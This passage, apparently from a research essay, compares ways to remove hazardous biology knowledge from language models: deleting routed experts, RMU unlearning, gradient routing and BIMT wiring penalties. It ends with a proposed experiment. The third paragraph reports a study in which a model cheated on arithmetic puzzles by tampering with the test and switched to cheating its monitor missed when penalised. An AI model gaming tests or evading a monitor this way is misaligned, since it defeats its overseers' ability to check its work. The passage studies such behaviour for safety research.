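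Jin and colleagues also included a control that BIMT studies lack. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from about 79% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%. The choice of experts therefore mattered, but most of the knowledge remained elsewhere in the model. Reaching the final score of 29.6% required an additional round of RMU.

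Their relearning test resembles a developer's own further training more than an attempt to restore the knowledge in a released model, which makes it less demanding. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the biology score in Qwen3.5 was 42.8% with their method and 78.3% with RMU. But the removable experts could absorb new biology during the fine-tuning, because the researchers deleted them only afterward. The fine-tuning data also left out life science.

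Routing can also remove an unintended behavior. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by tampering with the test. Their monitor detected only one kind of cheating. When they penalized the cheating it detected, the model switched to another kind on about 26% of attempts. When they instead routed the flagged attempts into removable neurons and deleted those neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. Deleting the same neurons after training without routing left cheating at about 22%, so the improvement came from routing with the monitor's labels.

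### What a wiring penalty groups together

A wiring penalty favors whatever grouping keeps connections short, whereas routing uses labels to choose what goes together. No term in BIMT's loss distinguishes dangerous virology from ordinary cell biology. If the two share many features, the network with the lowest loss will probably keep them together.

The penalty even favors sharing neurons between capabilities, which makes a clean cut difficult. Suppose two capabilities need the same feature, which a neuron calculates from two inputs. The inputs are in the middle of a page one unit wide, and the neurons that use the feature are at the left and right edges. All weights are 1 and the layers are 0.1 apart. A single shared neuron in the middle has two input connections of length 0.1 and two output connections of length 0.6, for a total penalty of 1.4. If each capability has its own copy of the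 neuron at its own edge, each copy has two input connections of length 0.6 and one output connection of length 0.1, for a total penalty of 2.6. Plain L1 also favors sharing, with a total of 4 instead of 6.

This helps with the third condition, since the penalty discourages backup copies, but it works against the second. In selective gradient masking, by contrast, training on biology articles can't change the general weights, so the reserved neurons have to learn whatever those weights don't already provide, even if that duplicates something.

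BIMT's advantage over routing is that developers don't have to know in advance what to look for. Routing requires them to name the capability before or during training and to label at least some examples of it. A wiring penalty might reveal a module for something nobody thought to label, but someone would still have to work out what the module does before deciding to delete it.

### An experiment on a language model

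No published work appears to have used a length-weighted penalty to remove a capability from a language model. The closest work, *TopoLM* and *Topoformer* (2025), organizes a transformer in space without penalizing each weight by its length. *Topoformer* creates this spatial organization by restricting parts of the attention layers to local connections.

The Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues would be a good starting point, because it already provides reference values for removal and relearning. A BIMT version could proceed as follows:

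1. Train one transformer with L1 and one with a length-weighted penalty and swaps, adjusting the penalties until both have the same number of weights and the same loss on general text. Train a third without the biology articles.
2. Divide the first two into modules with a program that uses no topic labels.
3. Use one set of biology articles to find the module in each model whose deletion does the most damage to biology for the least damage to other subjects.
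4. Delete that module and measure the loss on new articles about biology, related subjects and everything else. For comparison, delete equally many randomly chosen weights.
5. Fine-tune the models on biology and count the steps they need to recover.

The length penalty would matter if the module from the BIMT model could be removed more cleanly than the one from the L1 model. If both worked equally well, sparsity would be enough. Another useful test would be to delete the neurons in the L1 model that matter most for biology, chosen individually rather than by module. If that worked just as well, dividing the network into modules would not help with editing.

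Relearning would show whether the knowledge was gone. If the model recovered it in about 50 steps, as with RMU, the deletion would have mostly cut off access to it. If the model needed about as many steps as the one trained without the biology articles, the module would have contained nearly all of the knowledge.
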